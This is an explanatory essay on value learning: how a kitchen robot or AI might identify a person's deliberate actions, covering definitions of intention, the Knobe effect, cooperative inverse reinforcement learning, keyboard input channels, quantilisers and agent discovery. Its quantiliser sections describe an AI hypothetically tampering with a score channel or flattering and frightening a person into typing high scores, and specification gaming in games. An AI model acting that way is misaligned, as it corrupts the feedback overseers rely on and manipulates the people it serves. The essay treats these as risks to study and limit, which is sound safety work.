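The definitions give different results if there is a 20% chance that a housemate will come home and soak any dry lentils while avoiding the card, which makes not pouring worth 2. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the cook who pours intends soft lentils whatever the housemate does. Under the newer definition, it is enough to guarantee soft lentils on the evenings when the housemate stays away, because they will soften anyway on the others. The cook therefore doesn't intentionally cause the soft lentils on an evening when the housemate would have soaked them.

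A second change matters more for value learning. Suppose there is no housemate, and pouring produces ordinary soft lentils, worth 10, half the time and perfect ones, worth 12, the other half. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's best-outcome rule, the cook intends only the perfect ones. Under the newer definition, the cook intentionally causes whichever result they get, because guaranteeing only one of the two would still leave a reason to pour. A learner using the older rule might treat a good dinner as a failed attempt at a perfect one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw that their rule sounds odd when chance is important, since someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the jackpot, and it's strange to say that they intend to.

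*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates the test in practical terms, as whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were certain to occur anyway. But Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention with which someone acts, which differs from intentional action. We can use their definition to identify the cook's purpose in pouring once we know that the cook decided to pour.

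Both definitions are seriously limited for the kitchen robot because they start from a causal model in which one variable is already marked as the person's action or decision. They also take as given the person's utilities, which a value learner is trying to find. The designers therefore can't first use the definitions to pick out the actions and then use the actions to work out the utilities. They would have to estimate both together or find some independent sign of deliberate action.

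The first formula also misses some deliberate actions. If the cook deliberately eats a fourth biscuit but would have been better off, by their own standards, stopping at three, then according to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner they didn't intend to eat it. Inverse reinforcement learning usually allows for such lapses, but a detector built on the first formula would exclude them and make the cook look more consistent than they are.

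The verdicts also depend on how the model divides the world into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person intended the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, the person intended the death. A philosopher can argue about which model is appropriate, but in a learned, unlabelled model, training has already determined how events are grouped.

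### Hard cases for a value learner

A sneeze is the easiest case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that a person having an epileptic seizure didn't intend it, since they couldn't have done otherwise, and the same is true of most sneezes. The learner should ignore the sneeze but count as deliberate the cook's turn away from the bowl just before it, which is good evidence that the cook doesn't want to sneeze on the lentils.

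It is harder to tell whether a habit is deliberate, such as when the cook salts every pot without thinking about it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a legal definition from Duff, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about $X$ if they want $X$, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't require planning, so a habit can qualify. But if the cook adds salt even when they know the stock is already salty, they act the same way when the outcome is guaranteed, so it is doubtful that they were salting for the taste. The learner should treat a habit as weaker evidence of what the cook wants tonight, because it probably shows what was worth doing when the cook acquired it, which may differ.

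What someone tried to do can differ from what happened. For example, a cook tries to pour water from a jug into a bowl, but the jug slips and the water goes over the counter. Ward and colleagues adopt a requirement from Hal Ashton, who studies definitions of intent for algorithms, that intent must not depend on success. The learner should therefore list the action as an attempt to pour water into the bowl, even though the water never went in, and should not conclude that the cook wanted to wet the counter.

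Typing errors raise the same issue and are harder to detect. Suppose the cook orders lentils online and types 11 bags instead of 1. The cook placed the order deliberately but didn't mean to ask for 11 bags, and the shop's records look the same as if they had. The learner should treat the order as noisy evidence of what the cook meant to type. If the cook corrects it a minute later, the learner should give the correction more weight. Even a keyboard used as a dedicated input channel therefore carries some signals that nobody intended.

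If someone points a gun at the cook and demands the lentils, the cook may have no other feasible action than to hand them over. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the cook then does so unintentionally, but the same act is intentional if we count refusing and being shot as an alternative. A value learner should include that alternative, because the choice shows that the cook would rather lose the lentils than die. But the learner also has to include the gun in the situation it associates with the action, or it will infer that the cook likes giving food to strangers.

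When a person has been deceived, we need to know what they believed to work out what they intended. Suppose somebody swaps the labels on the salt and the sugar, and the cook puts salt in their tea. This is good evidence that the cook wants sweet tea and no evidence that they want salty tea. A robot that saw the swap knows more than the cook, and it will draw the wrong conclusion if it interprets the cook's choice using its own knowledge. Both formal definitions avoid this mistake because they use the person's own beliefs. They also handle an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, gets so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

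The last case involves no movement. Leaving the lentils to soak overnight is a deliberate action if the cook chose it, and a mistake if they forgot about dinner. The learner can include "leave them alone" among the available actions, but as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out, when doing nothing is the action in question, it must be compared with some other action. Draining the lentils early would be a sensible comparison here. The learner also can't count everything the cook leaves undone, since there are countless such things at any moment. It should count an omission when the cook had the alternative in mind and a reason to reject it. An alarm set for the morning would be good evidence of that.

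### People call harmful side effects intentional

The designers could show people clips from the kitchen and ask which events were intentional, instead of relying on a formula. *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) found that people's answers depend on something other than what the person acting was trying to do.

Knobe wrote two versions of a short story. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other version is the same except that the programme helps the environment. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of the versions at random. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said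 the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally.

Under both formal definitions, the chairman intended neither effect, because he would have started the programme even if the environment had been certain to change in the same way without it. Knobe then tried a military story on 42 more people. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends a squad there, which moves the soldiers either into or out of the line of fire. The harmful effect was called intentional by 77% of people, and the helpful effect by 30%. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise. Those who assigned more of either were more likely to call the effect intentional.

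The result has held up well with the original story. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, which tracks replications of the experiment, lists two successes. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) found a somewhat larger effect than Knobe's. The other success is from *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues), which reran 40 studies from the field and replicated about 70% of them. The clearest estimate is from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which used a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm version, 90.5% called the side effect intentional, compared with 7.5% in the help version.

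At least one attempt to replicate the asymmetry failed. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave 16 scenarios to 416 Iranian students and didn't find it in any of them. Because the scenarios were newly written and only 26 students read each one, this casts more doubt on how widely the effect applies than on Knobe's original finding. That doubt is relevant to the robot's designers because their clips of people cooking will also be quite unlike Knobe's story about a chairman.

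Researchers disagree about the cause. Knobe thinks moral considerations help shape how people ordinarily use the word "intentionally", and in later work he treats the concept itself as partly moral. Others, including Adams and Steadman, think readers form further beliefs about the chairman's attitudes, which could explain their answers without any moral element in the concept. Researchers also disagree about whether people who call the harm intentional are making a mistake. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the size of the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether someone was a manager, and they conclude that there is almost certainly no single true explanation. This conclusion seems too strong, because one mechanism could have a stronger effect in some people than in others.

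If Knobe is right, a label of "intentional" partly reflects the labeller's disapproval. If readers are instead inferring the chairman's attitudes, a value learner may be able to learn something useful from the labels. A chairman who accepts harm to the environment for profit reveals that he cares less about the environment than about money, while accepting a benefit reveals almost nothing, since nearly anyone would. But he doesn't want the harm under either explanation, and a learner that believed the 90.5% of labellers who called it intentional would conclude that he does.

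Using a language model to write the labels may not avoid the problem. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) asked three small language models to rate how intentional the side effects were in 80 scenarios. The models gave good and bad effects similar ratings before they were fine-tuned to follow instructions, but rated bad effects as more intentional afterwards. The earlier versions may have been poor at answering the question, so their similar ratings don't establish that they judged intention more accurately.

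The designers might get better labels with a narrower question, such as whether the person would still have acted if the effect was going to happen anyway. The answer would be closer to what a value learner needs, though we can't tell from Knobe's experiments whether people would treat harmful and helpful effects more evenly when answering it.

### What a detector has to find

Suppose one cook leaves a bowl of lentils on a counter overnight to soak, and another leaves one there because he has forgotten it. If recordings of the two bowls have identical frames, any function of the frames alone must give them the same label. The function $g$ that the designers want must also use what the model represents about the cook's beliefs and wishes, what else the cook could have done, and whether the cook would have acted differently with different beliefs or wishes.

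In ordinary scenes, a visual pattern can be a good guide to what someone is deliberately doing. Anscombe observed that we can usually look at someone and say what they are doing, and that our description will mostly match their own. A detector that had learned only what pouring from a jug into a bowl looks like would therefore be right about most cooks. But it would give the same answer for a cook who was pouring at gunpoint, or one who thought the jug of vinegar held water, and a value learner would then draw the wrong conclusion about what the cook wants.

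## Telling the system in advance: dedicated input channels and built-in models of people

The designers might not have to search for the person's actions if they decide in advance where those actions will appear. They could give the person a keyboard and treat every signal from it as something the person did. Or they could write part of the world model themselves, including a variable for the person's action, and let the robot learn the rest.

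### A game in which the robot sees the person's moves

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the person's actions as given. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.

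"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" presents a game designed to fix two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches people get their morning coffee and adopts their goals will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help the people get theirs. The ordinary method also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

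The game's designers specify the possible world states, the set of human actions $\mathcal{A}^H$ and the set of robot actions $\mathcal{A}^R$. They also specify the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions, the possible values of $\theta$, and the reward for every combination of state, actions and $\theta$. At each step, both players observe the state, choose an action, and then observe each other's choice.

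The robot therefore receives an element of $\mathcal{A}^H$ at every step, and only $\theta$ is hidden from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can play optimally using only the current state, the robot's beliefs about $\theta$ and, in the human's case, $\theta$ itself. A robot in a kitchen would also need beliefs about what the person had just done and about which of its observations were actions.

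In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49 and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, because they're worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. The robot would infer that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. The person does better by making one of each, provided the robot takes this as a sign that they value both about equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person has given up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

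This lesson works only if the robot knows what the person made. If it had to judge from video and mistook one of each for two paperclips, it would make 90 paperclips, worth 44.1, which is worse than if the person hadn't tried to teach it anything.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues later reduced the computation needed to solve the game by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human has full information (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Their method can also drop the assumption that the human is rational, and it handles larger sets of human actions, though the designers still have to supply the set.

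### A keyboard instead of a kitchen

In the 2021 exchange, Kosoy suggested that it might be enough for the AI to look at a specific channel for human actions, such as what the person posts on Facebook. In reply, Byrnes contrasted a robot watching a cook with a person typing at a keyboard, and agreed that the keyboard seems to avoid the search for the person's actions.

The keyboard is a dedicated input channel, so the designers treat its every signal as the person's action. Each keystroke then gives the system a labelled example, made up of everything that had happened so far and the key that the person pressed next. The system can use supervised learning, which means learning from inputs paired with correct answers, to estimate

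$$\pi(k_t \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$ and $k_t$ is the next key. The function $\pi$ is a model of the person's policy. The system can also apply it to imagined situations, such as what the person would type if the shop ran out of lentils.

The system may use any number of unlabelled patterns to compute $\pi$. The designers don't have to decode them, because they only need to know what the output means, and they chose the output themselves. Byrnes thought that even a system built like the cortex could learn this way.

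However, the channel only labels keystrokes. Someone who orders lentils online might press twenty keys, none of which means "order lentils". The order is a pattern in the keystrokes and in what the shop does with them, so it is represented somewhere among the system's unlabelled variables. Byrnes similarly said that anything beyond the keystroke predictions is again "World-model Pattern #8673028". He was also unsure how to get from a model of someone's typing to what they want. Kosoy suggested using a mathematical measure of goal-directedness for that step, but warned that it might require knowing how the person would act in situations that never arise.

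Byrnes saw a way to finish the plan without that step. The designers add a second channel, through which the person reports how things are going, and the system learns to predict these reports too. It then looks for something the person might plausibly type that would lead to a good report. The system never has to represent the person's wishes in a form anyone can read.

### When the channel stops carrying the person's choices

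Some keystrokes aren't deliberate. Someone ordering one bag of lentils may type 11 by mistake, or a cat may walk across the keys. A learner that allows for noise can cope with a few of these keystrokes. Kosoy worried about a more serious failure, in which something hijacks the channel.

Suppose the person types a score from 0 to 10 every evening, and the AI chooses what to do by predicting the score. It could get a 10 by helping to make a good dinner. It could also get one by running a program that writes "10" into the log, or by persuading a housemate to type it. The designers' assumption that every signal is the person's action would then be false, but the log would look the same as if the person had typed the score.

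Kosoy noted that a robust way to locate the person's brain wouldn't remove the danger, because something could "hack" the person as well. For example, an AI could flatter or frighten someone until they chose to type 10. A perfect detector of deliberate actions would count that choice, because it was deliberate. Even if the designers could reliably find a person's actions in a world model, the system could therefore still learn from choices it had manipulated.

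One response would be to define what it means for a person to be unhacked and learn only from unhacked people. Kosoy thought this definition might be unnecessary if the AI avoids situations where the channel's content diverges from what the designers intended. The suggested method was to imitate the person, with limited optimisation added.

### How a quantiliser limits the risk

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post *New paper* (2015) summarises a way to limit optimisation proposed by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI research fellow. An ordinary maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility. A quantiliser starts with a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top 1%, or some other fraction, of that distribution.

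Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the person would take action $a$, and let $q$ be the fraction. To sample from the top fraction, the quantiliser discards all the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1. This multiplies each of them by $1/q$, except that the action at the cut-off may be only partly included. The probability that the quantiliser takes action $a$ therefore satisfies

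$$Q_q(a)\le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

If the person would take a harmful action with probability 0.000001 and $q$ is 0.01, the quantiliser takes it with probability at most $0.000001/0.01=0.0001$. This holds no matter how highly the system ranks the action.

In this invented example, an AI chooses what to type on a cook's behalf. The last plan gets an enormous predicted score because it tampers with the channel that carries the scores.

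| Plan | Probability that the cook would do it | Predicted score | Probability under a 1% quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the usual lentils | 0.9 | 5 | 0 |
| Try a new recipe | 0.095 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Plan the whole week's meals | 0.004999 | 9 | 0.4999 |
| Tamper with the scores | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

A maximiser would tamper with the scores every time. The quantiliser does so once in 10,000 times, and its other plans score about 8.0 on average, compared with 5.2 for a system that imitates the cook. The quantiliser is still 100 times as likely as the cook to tamper, so the cook's own probability of tampering has to be very small.

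The same reasoning limits expected costs. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that a quantiliser sampling from the top 1% incurs at most 100 times the expected cost of following the original distribution, and that no strategy with the same cost limit performs better. Kosoy applied this limit to corruption of the channel. If the user's behaviour would lead to corruption with probability $\epsilon$ and the quantiliser samples from the top fraction $\phi$, the AI's probability of corruption is at most $\epsilon/\phi$. Kosoy regarded quantilising only as proof that a suitable strategy exists, since an AI with the right knowledge might find a better one that is equally safe.

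### Where the bound becomes weak

Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose that taking over the score channel requires five unusual messages in a row, and that the cook would send each with probability 0.001. The cook would then send all five with probability $10^{-15}$. A system that ranks whole sequences and samples from the top 1% would send them with probability at most $10^{-13}$. If the system instead quantilises one message at a time, each message can have a probability as high as 0.1, so the whole sequence can have a probability of $10^{-5}$, which is ten billion times the cook's.

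Kosoy's version quantilises over short stretches. During each stretch, the system optimises only for how the user will evaluate things at the end of that stretch, not for a long-term goal. This removes the reason to send the first message as preparation for the fifth. The system could still send five messages that each happen to look good to the user when they arrive.

The system also has to estimate $D$ from data. If the cook's true probability of tampering is 0.000001 but the learned model estimates it as 0.0001, the bound becomes 0.01. The designers would find it hard to catch this mistake, because they would need to watch about three million choices with no tampering to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million.

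A very accurate model could create the opposite difficulty. If it could predict the cook's next keystroke with near certainty, the quantiliser would have almost nothing to choose from and would mostly imitate the cook. Any remaining spread in the distribution might reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, which needn't match anything a person would do.

A contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, considers how to train a quantiliser an open problem. A rough substitute is to draw 100 actions from a model of the person and take the best. If a harmful action has probability 0.000001 in each draw, the chance that it appears among the 100 is at most 0.0001, the same limit as before. This requires no new training method, only a good model of the person.

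*How Useful Is Quantilization For Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three games with misleading scores. A car earned points for being far to the right, but the aim was to reach the finish quickly. A simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, but the aim was to stay up and move forward. A pinball program earned the usual game score, but the designer didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

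Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three games. Carey trained quantilisers on recordings of people playing, and they did better than reinforcement learning at what the designer wanted. In the hopping game, the quantiliser that used the top 1% also did much better than plain imitation, but those that used larger fractions didn't improve on it much. In the other two games, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, so the abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks is too strong.

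The theory would have suggested a different winner, because only the pinball game met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. The guarantee requires a limit on how much the score can undervalue an action. Without that limit, people's recorded behaviour could include terrible actions and still look fine on average because excellent ones offset them, and a quantiliser might select the terrible ones. Carey proves that imitation still has a guarantee in this case but quantilisation does not.

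All these methods also need $D$ to be a distribution over actions that the AI can take. That's easy at a shared keyboard, but for the kitchen robot the designers would have to translate the cook's arm movements into motor commands or have people operate the robot by remote control, which would itself be a dedicated input channel.

### Could a system like this discover anything new?

Byrnes agreed that corruption of the channel was a concern, but he was more worried that such a system would stop improving long before unsafe systems did. He wants an advanced AI to be capable of tasks such as finding a new way to think about the alignment problem. He expects this to take trial and error among possible thoughts, including many that the AI has never seen a person have.

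Kosoy gave two replies. The first was that, to a first approximation, the AI only has to be more capable than people, since it could then find solutions at least as good as theirs. An imitation of a person would start out about as capable as the person, and quantilising should improve on that. The second was that the AI can use any action that it confidently predicts a person could take with sufficient probability, not just actions it has seen.

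Kosoy's second reply corrects a misunderstanding, but the formula limits good actions as well as harmful ones. If an expert has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching some insight today, a system that samples once from the top 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. The system has much better prospects of making discoveries that consist of many small steps, because selection at each step can multiply the chances, as it did for the five messages. But a system that gains capability this way also loses much of the bound's protection, so its safety depends mainly on whether the user can recognise a bad step when evaluating it.

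Byrnes estimated that a person has perhaps five thoughts a second, and a thought can change the person's world model without causing any visible action. His objection was that an AI imitating the person has access to the keystrokes but not to those changes. He thought the AI might still learn to reproduce them if it used the same kind of model and inference algorithm as the brain, but he was less hopeful that brain recordings would help much. If the imitation worked, he thought, the quantilising would be unnecessary, and designers could instead run the imitation faster than a person thinks and rely on its similarity to a person for safety.

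Kosoy didn't see why the hidden changes should be especially difficult, since almost every real system has parts that nobody observes. Kosoy also doubted that the designers need pointers to particular parts of the AI's model of the person, as long as the model predicts the person's actions accurately. The second point is right for situations like those in the data. The three kitchen networks had different variables but predicted the hand and the water equally well, so an imitator could use any of them. Their predictions differed once somebody intervened, though, and an AI that thinks faster or longer than any person will apply its model of that person to situations that the data don't cover.

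Kosoy and Byrnes also disagreed about whether anyone will find learning algorithms that are both powerful enough and provably reliable. Kosoy takes human brains and deep learning as evidence that such algorithms exist and that somebody could describe mathematically what they're good at. Byrnes replied that nobody has a performance guarantee for the brain or for AlphaGo, the Go program that beat leading players. That shows how much work remains, but the lack of a proof so far is only weak evidence that nobody will find one.

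### Writing the part of the model that describes people

A keyboard doesn't help a robot learn from a cook who isn't typing. In that case, the designers could write the part of the world model that describes people and leave the rest to learning. Their code might declare that there are such things as humans, that each has goals $\theta$, and that a human in situation $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

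$$P(a\mid s,\theta)\propto e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}$$

Inverse reinforcement learning often uses this rule for imperfect rationality. $Q$ is now written $Q_\theta$ because it depends on the goals. The robot would learn what kitchens look like, how water behaves and which goals this cook has.

The variable $a$ now has a name because a programmer wrote it, but the designers still can't be sure that the robot will use it for the cook's actions. The code describes how a human chooses, but not which shapes on camera are human or which of their movements are choices. How the robot makes those distinctions depends on training, which rewards only prediction.

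Byrnes described two ways this could go wrong. In the first, the robot applies the human model to things that aren't human, such as teddy bears. Suppose a child walks a teddy bear across the counter towards some biscuits and around a bowl in the way. The robot can predict the bear's path well by assuming that the bear wants biscuits and usually picks the better route, so training may reward the robot for using the human model here. If the designers have told the robot to look after whatever the human model describes, it will weigh the bear's welfare against the child's.

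The second failure is that the robot stops using the human model for people. It might model them from scratch instead, as it would a complicated machine. The human model would still be in the code, along with any instructions about caring for humans, but the robot would no longer apply it to actual humans. Byrnes worries that the robot would then disregard the welfare of some or all of them.

This failure becomes more likely as the robot gets better at prediction. Suppose the built-in rule typically gives a probability of 0.6 to what the cook does next, and a model the robot has learned gives it 0.9. After 100 actions, the data favour the learned model by a factor of $(0.9/0.6)^{100}$, or about $4\times10^{17}$. Even if the designers initially made the built-in rule a million times more probable than the learned model, 35 actions would outweigh that.

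Making the built-in rule more accurate would slow this down. But the designers would have to describe the many ways people are irrational well enough that learning couldn't improve on their description. They could also force the robot to use the human model whenever it makes predictions about a person. The robot would then need a reliable way to recognise people, which is another pointer, though a much easier one than recognising which of their movements are deliberate. Even then, the robot might meet this requirement by passing its predictions through $a$ in its own code, so that $a$ no longer meant "action".

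### Holtman's large variables

Koen Holtman argues that engineers routinely combine coded and learned parts, which is a good reason to think such a model can be built. A programmer can write the probability table for how a human chooses and keep it fixed, while a learning algorithm fills in the table for how a bowl of lentils looks under a kitchen lamp.

Byrnes's difficulty arises after the robot adds variables of its own. One of his examples is a variable that a programmer has labelled "infinite series". As the robot learns more mathematics, the programmer's version may miss much of what it now knows. The robot could then make a new variable and stop using the old one, or keep the old one and use it for the wrong things. The label is just a comment in the code, so it would stay the same in either case.

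In Holtman's designs, one variable typically stands for a huge part of the world's state, so a robot could learn about infinite series without adding anything to the graph. This answers the objection about new variables, at least if the graph's large variables are enough for the designers' purposes.

To use such a graph for value learning, the designers would need a variable for what the person does. They could use $S_t$ for the state of the kitchen, $A_t$ for the robot's action and $H_t$ for the person's action, with arrows from all three to the next state, $S_{t+1}$. This is essentially the layout of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. If the training data include a record of $H_t$, either from a dedicated input channel or from somebody who labels the footage, the robot can learn the functions and the label will be correct.

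Without a record, the robot will use $H_t$ for whatever helps it predict $S_{t+1}$. That could be the movement of the person's hand, a draught that blows the curtain, or a mixture of both. The variable that a programmer had labelled "the person's action" would then represent something else. Large variables keep the designers' graph stable while the robot learns, but they don't determine what $H_t$ represents.

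### Giving the system an infant's knowledge of agents

Human infants seem to get roughly this kind of help. According to research on "core knowledge", they start with knowledge of objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other people's mental states. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) draw on this research in *Possible principles for aligned structure learning agents*, where they propose building similar knowledge into AI systems that learn the causal structure of their world. A system with this knowledge would expect to find agents in the world, and would have less to learn before it could recognise them.

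One of their examples is the rule that objects can't interact at a distance but agents can. A spoon moves when something touches it, while a cook may turn round when somebody in the doorway speaks. If two things seem to affect each other from across the room, the system can infer that at least one is an agent. The rule is more useful to the designers than a label in the code because it connects the word "agent" to a pattern the robot can look for.

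The rule isn't reliable enough to use alone. When the cook tells a voice-controlled tap to run, the two interact at a distance, but the rule doesn't identify which of them is the agent. A remote control and a television would also satisfy the rule. Infants apparently combine many such clues, and a robot would have to as well. A system that correctly identified the cook would still have to separate the cook's deliberate actions from sneezes and slips.

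Da Costa and colleagues also sketch a world model with built-in places for another agent's sensations, actions and internal states. They work in active inference, a theory which treats perception and action as ways of making an agent's observations fit its model of the world. Models in this tradition usually draw the boundary of an agent around the brain, so the position of an arm is part of the outside world and the agent's actions are the brain's influences on it. If somebody else lifts the cook's arm, the movement isn't the cook's action because it doesn't start in the cook's brain. But a sneeze and the slip that knocks over a spoon do start there, so this boundary doesn't separate them from deliberate actions.

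To fill these places, the system would assume that the other agent chooses actions by some known principle. It would then infer the agent's world model, which in active inference includes its preferences, from what it believes the agent saw and did. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this sounds ambitious, but point out that researchers in computational psychiatry already do something similar when they look for the model that best explains a patient's choices. Those researchers have the patient's choices as data, whereas the robot has to infer the cook's actions from video before it can explain them.

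Da Costa and colleagues cite experimental evidence from earlier work on simplified Atari games. In one study, a system that represented its theories of a game as short programs learned about as efficiently as people did. In a follow-up, researchers added core knowledge as a soft preference for certain kinds of program, and the system's progress became more like a person's. These results suggest that built-in knowledge can guide learning, but neither study tested whether a system could find a person's deliberate actions. The original system also chose among programs written in the same code as the game, so the correct explanation was always one of its options, an advantage that a kitchen robot wouldn't have.

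## Recognising an agent by how its behaviour responds to consequences

A robot might find people's decisions without labels by looking for variables in its world model that change when their effects change. For example, a cook who knows the lentils have already soaked will usually leave the tap alone, but a pump on a timer will run anyway.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into an algorithm. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow well, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

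### How the algorithm finds a decision

In the simplest example in *Discovering Agents*, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p=0.75$, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise. $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

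Each variable has a partner called a mechanism variable, written with a tilde. $X$ is where the mouse ends up on one occasion, while $\tilde X$ is the rule that links its choices to its positions, here given by the value of $p$. Similarly, $\tilde U$ contains $q$, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's rule for choosing.

An experimenter can push the mouse to the left once, which sets $X$ and gives the mouse no chance to adapt. Or the experimenter can change the ice for every round, which sets $\tilde X$, and let the mouse learn from repeated play. If $p$ falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the wrong way, so going left now succeeds with probability 0.7. A mouse that has learned this will go left, which shows that $\tilde X$ affects $\tilde D$. Unlike the mouse's choice, the slipperiness of the ice doesn't change when the cheese is moved.

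The full procedure has four steps:

1. The experimenter takes every ordered pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, varies one member of the pair and checks whether the other changes. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow. The mouse has three ordinary variables and three mechanism variables, so there are 30 pairs to test.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, $\tilde A\to\tilde B$, the experimenter stops $A$ from affecting anything else. If $\tilde B$ still responds to $\tilde A$, then $A$ matters for its own sake and not just for what it leads to.
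3. The experimenter reconnects $A$ and stops $B$ from affecting anything else. If $\tilde B$ no longer responds to $\tilde A$, it had been responding because of what $B$ brings about.
4. An arrow that passes both tests is "terminal". The algorithm labels $B$ a decision and $A$ a utility, meaning something the decision aims at. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

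For the mouse, the arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ passes both tests. The arrow from $\tilde X$ fails at step 2, because a mouse that finds cheese equally often wherever it stands has no reason to respond to the ice. The algorithm therefore labels $D$ a decision and $U$ a utility, and treats the mouse's position as a means.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct arrows and labels under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently. Only the mechanisms of decisions may have incoming terminal arrows. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form their own connected group.

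Real cooks don't respond optimally, so a weaker guarantee is more relevant to the kitchen. The algorithm still finds a decision if the model includes something the decision-maker cares about, or a step on the way to it, and the experimenter can make changes that the decision-maker notices and has reason to respond to. But it may then also mislabel other things as decisions.

### The timer test

To apply this to the kitchen network, we add a consequence. Let $S$ mean that the lentils are soft by dinner. Normally they soften only if the water rises ($W$), and the cook decides to soak them ($D$) on half of all evenings. If the lentils are already soaked, they will be soft whether or not the water rises. Suppose a cook who knows this decides to soak them with probability 0.05. A machine whose timer swings a mechanical arm and opens the tap on a random half of evenings still does so when the lentils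 are already soaked.

The robot can't observe $D$, but it can observe the hand ($M$) and the water, which still match the decision with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. On evenings with soaked lentils, the cook's hand moves with probability $0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1=0.14$.

| Probability of | Ordinary evening, cook or timer | Soaked lentils, cook | Soaked lentils, timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D=1$ | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
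| $M=1$ | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| $W=1$ | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

The cook's $\tilde D$ responds to $\tilde S$ even though softness affects nothing else in this small model. If the cook's decision no longer controlled the hand and the tap, it would not depend on whether the lentils needed soaking. So the arrow from $\tilde S$ to $\tilde D$ is terminal, and the algorithm labels $D$ a decision and $S$ a utility. The timer has no such arrow, so its $D$ is an ordinary chance variable.

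The test would also help to separate the cook's deliberate actions from their accidents. The cook sneezes equally often whether or not the lentils have soaked. They knock fewer spoons off the counter when they aren't pouring, so the rate of falling spoons responds to the news. But it would respond even if a falling spoon had no effects, so knocking spoons off fails step 3.

The soaked lentils also reveal $a$ and $b$, the probabilities that the hand and the water match the decision. Ordinary evenings determined only that $(2a-1)(2b-1)=0.48$. On evenings with soaked lentils, the hand's probability falls by 0.36 and the water's by 0.27. If the news changes only the decision, each drop is proportional to how closely the variable follows the decision, so

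$$\frac{2a-1}{2b-1}=\frac{0.36}{0.27}=\frac43$$

Combining this with the product gives $a=0.9$ and $b=0.8$, or the mirror-image solution that swaps the two values of $D$. The robot can work this out just by observing both kinds of evening, without touching anyone's hand.

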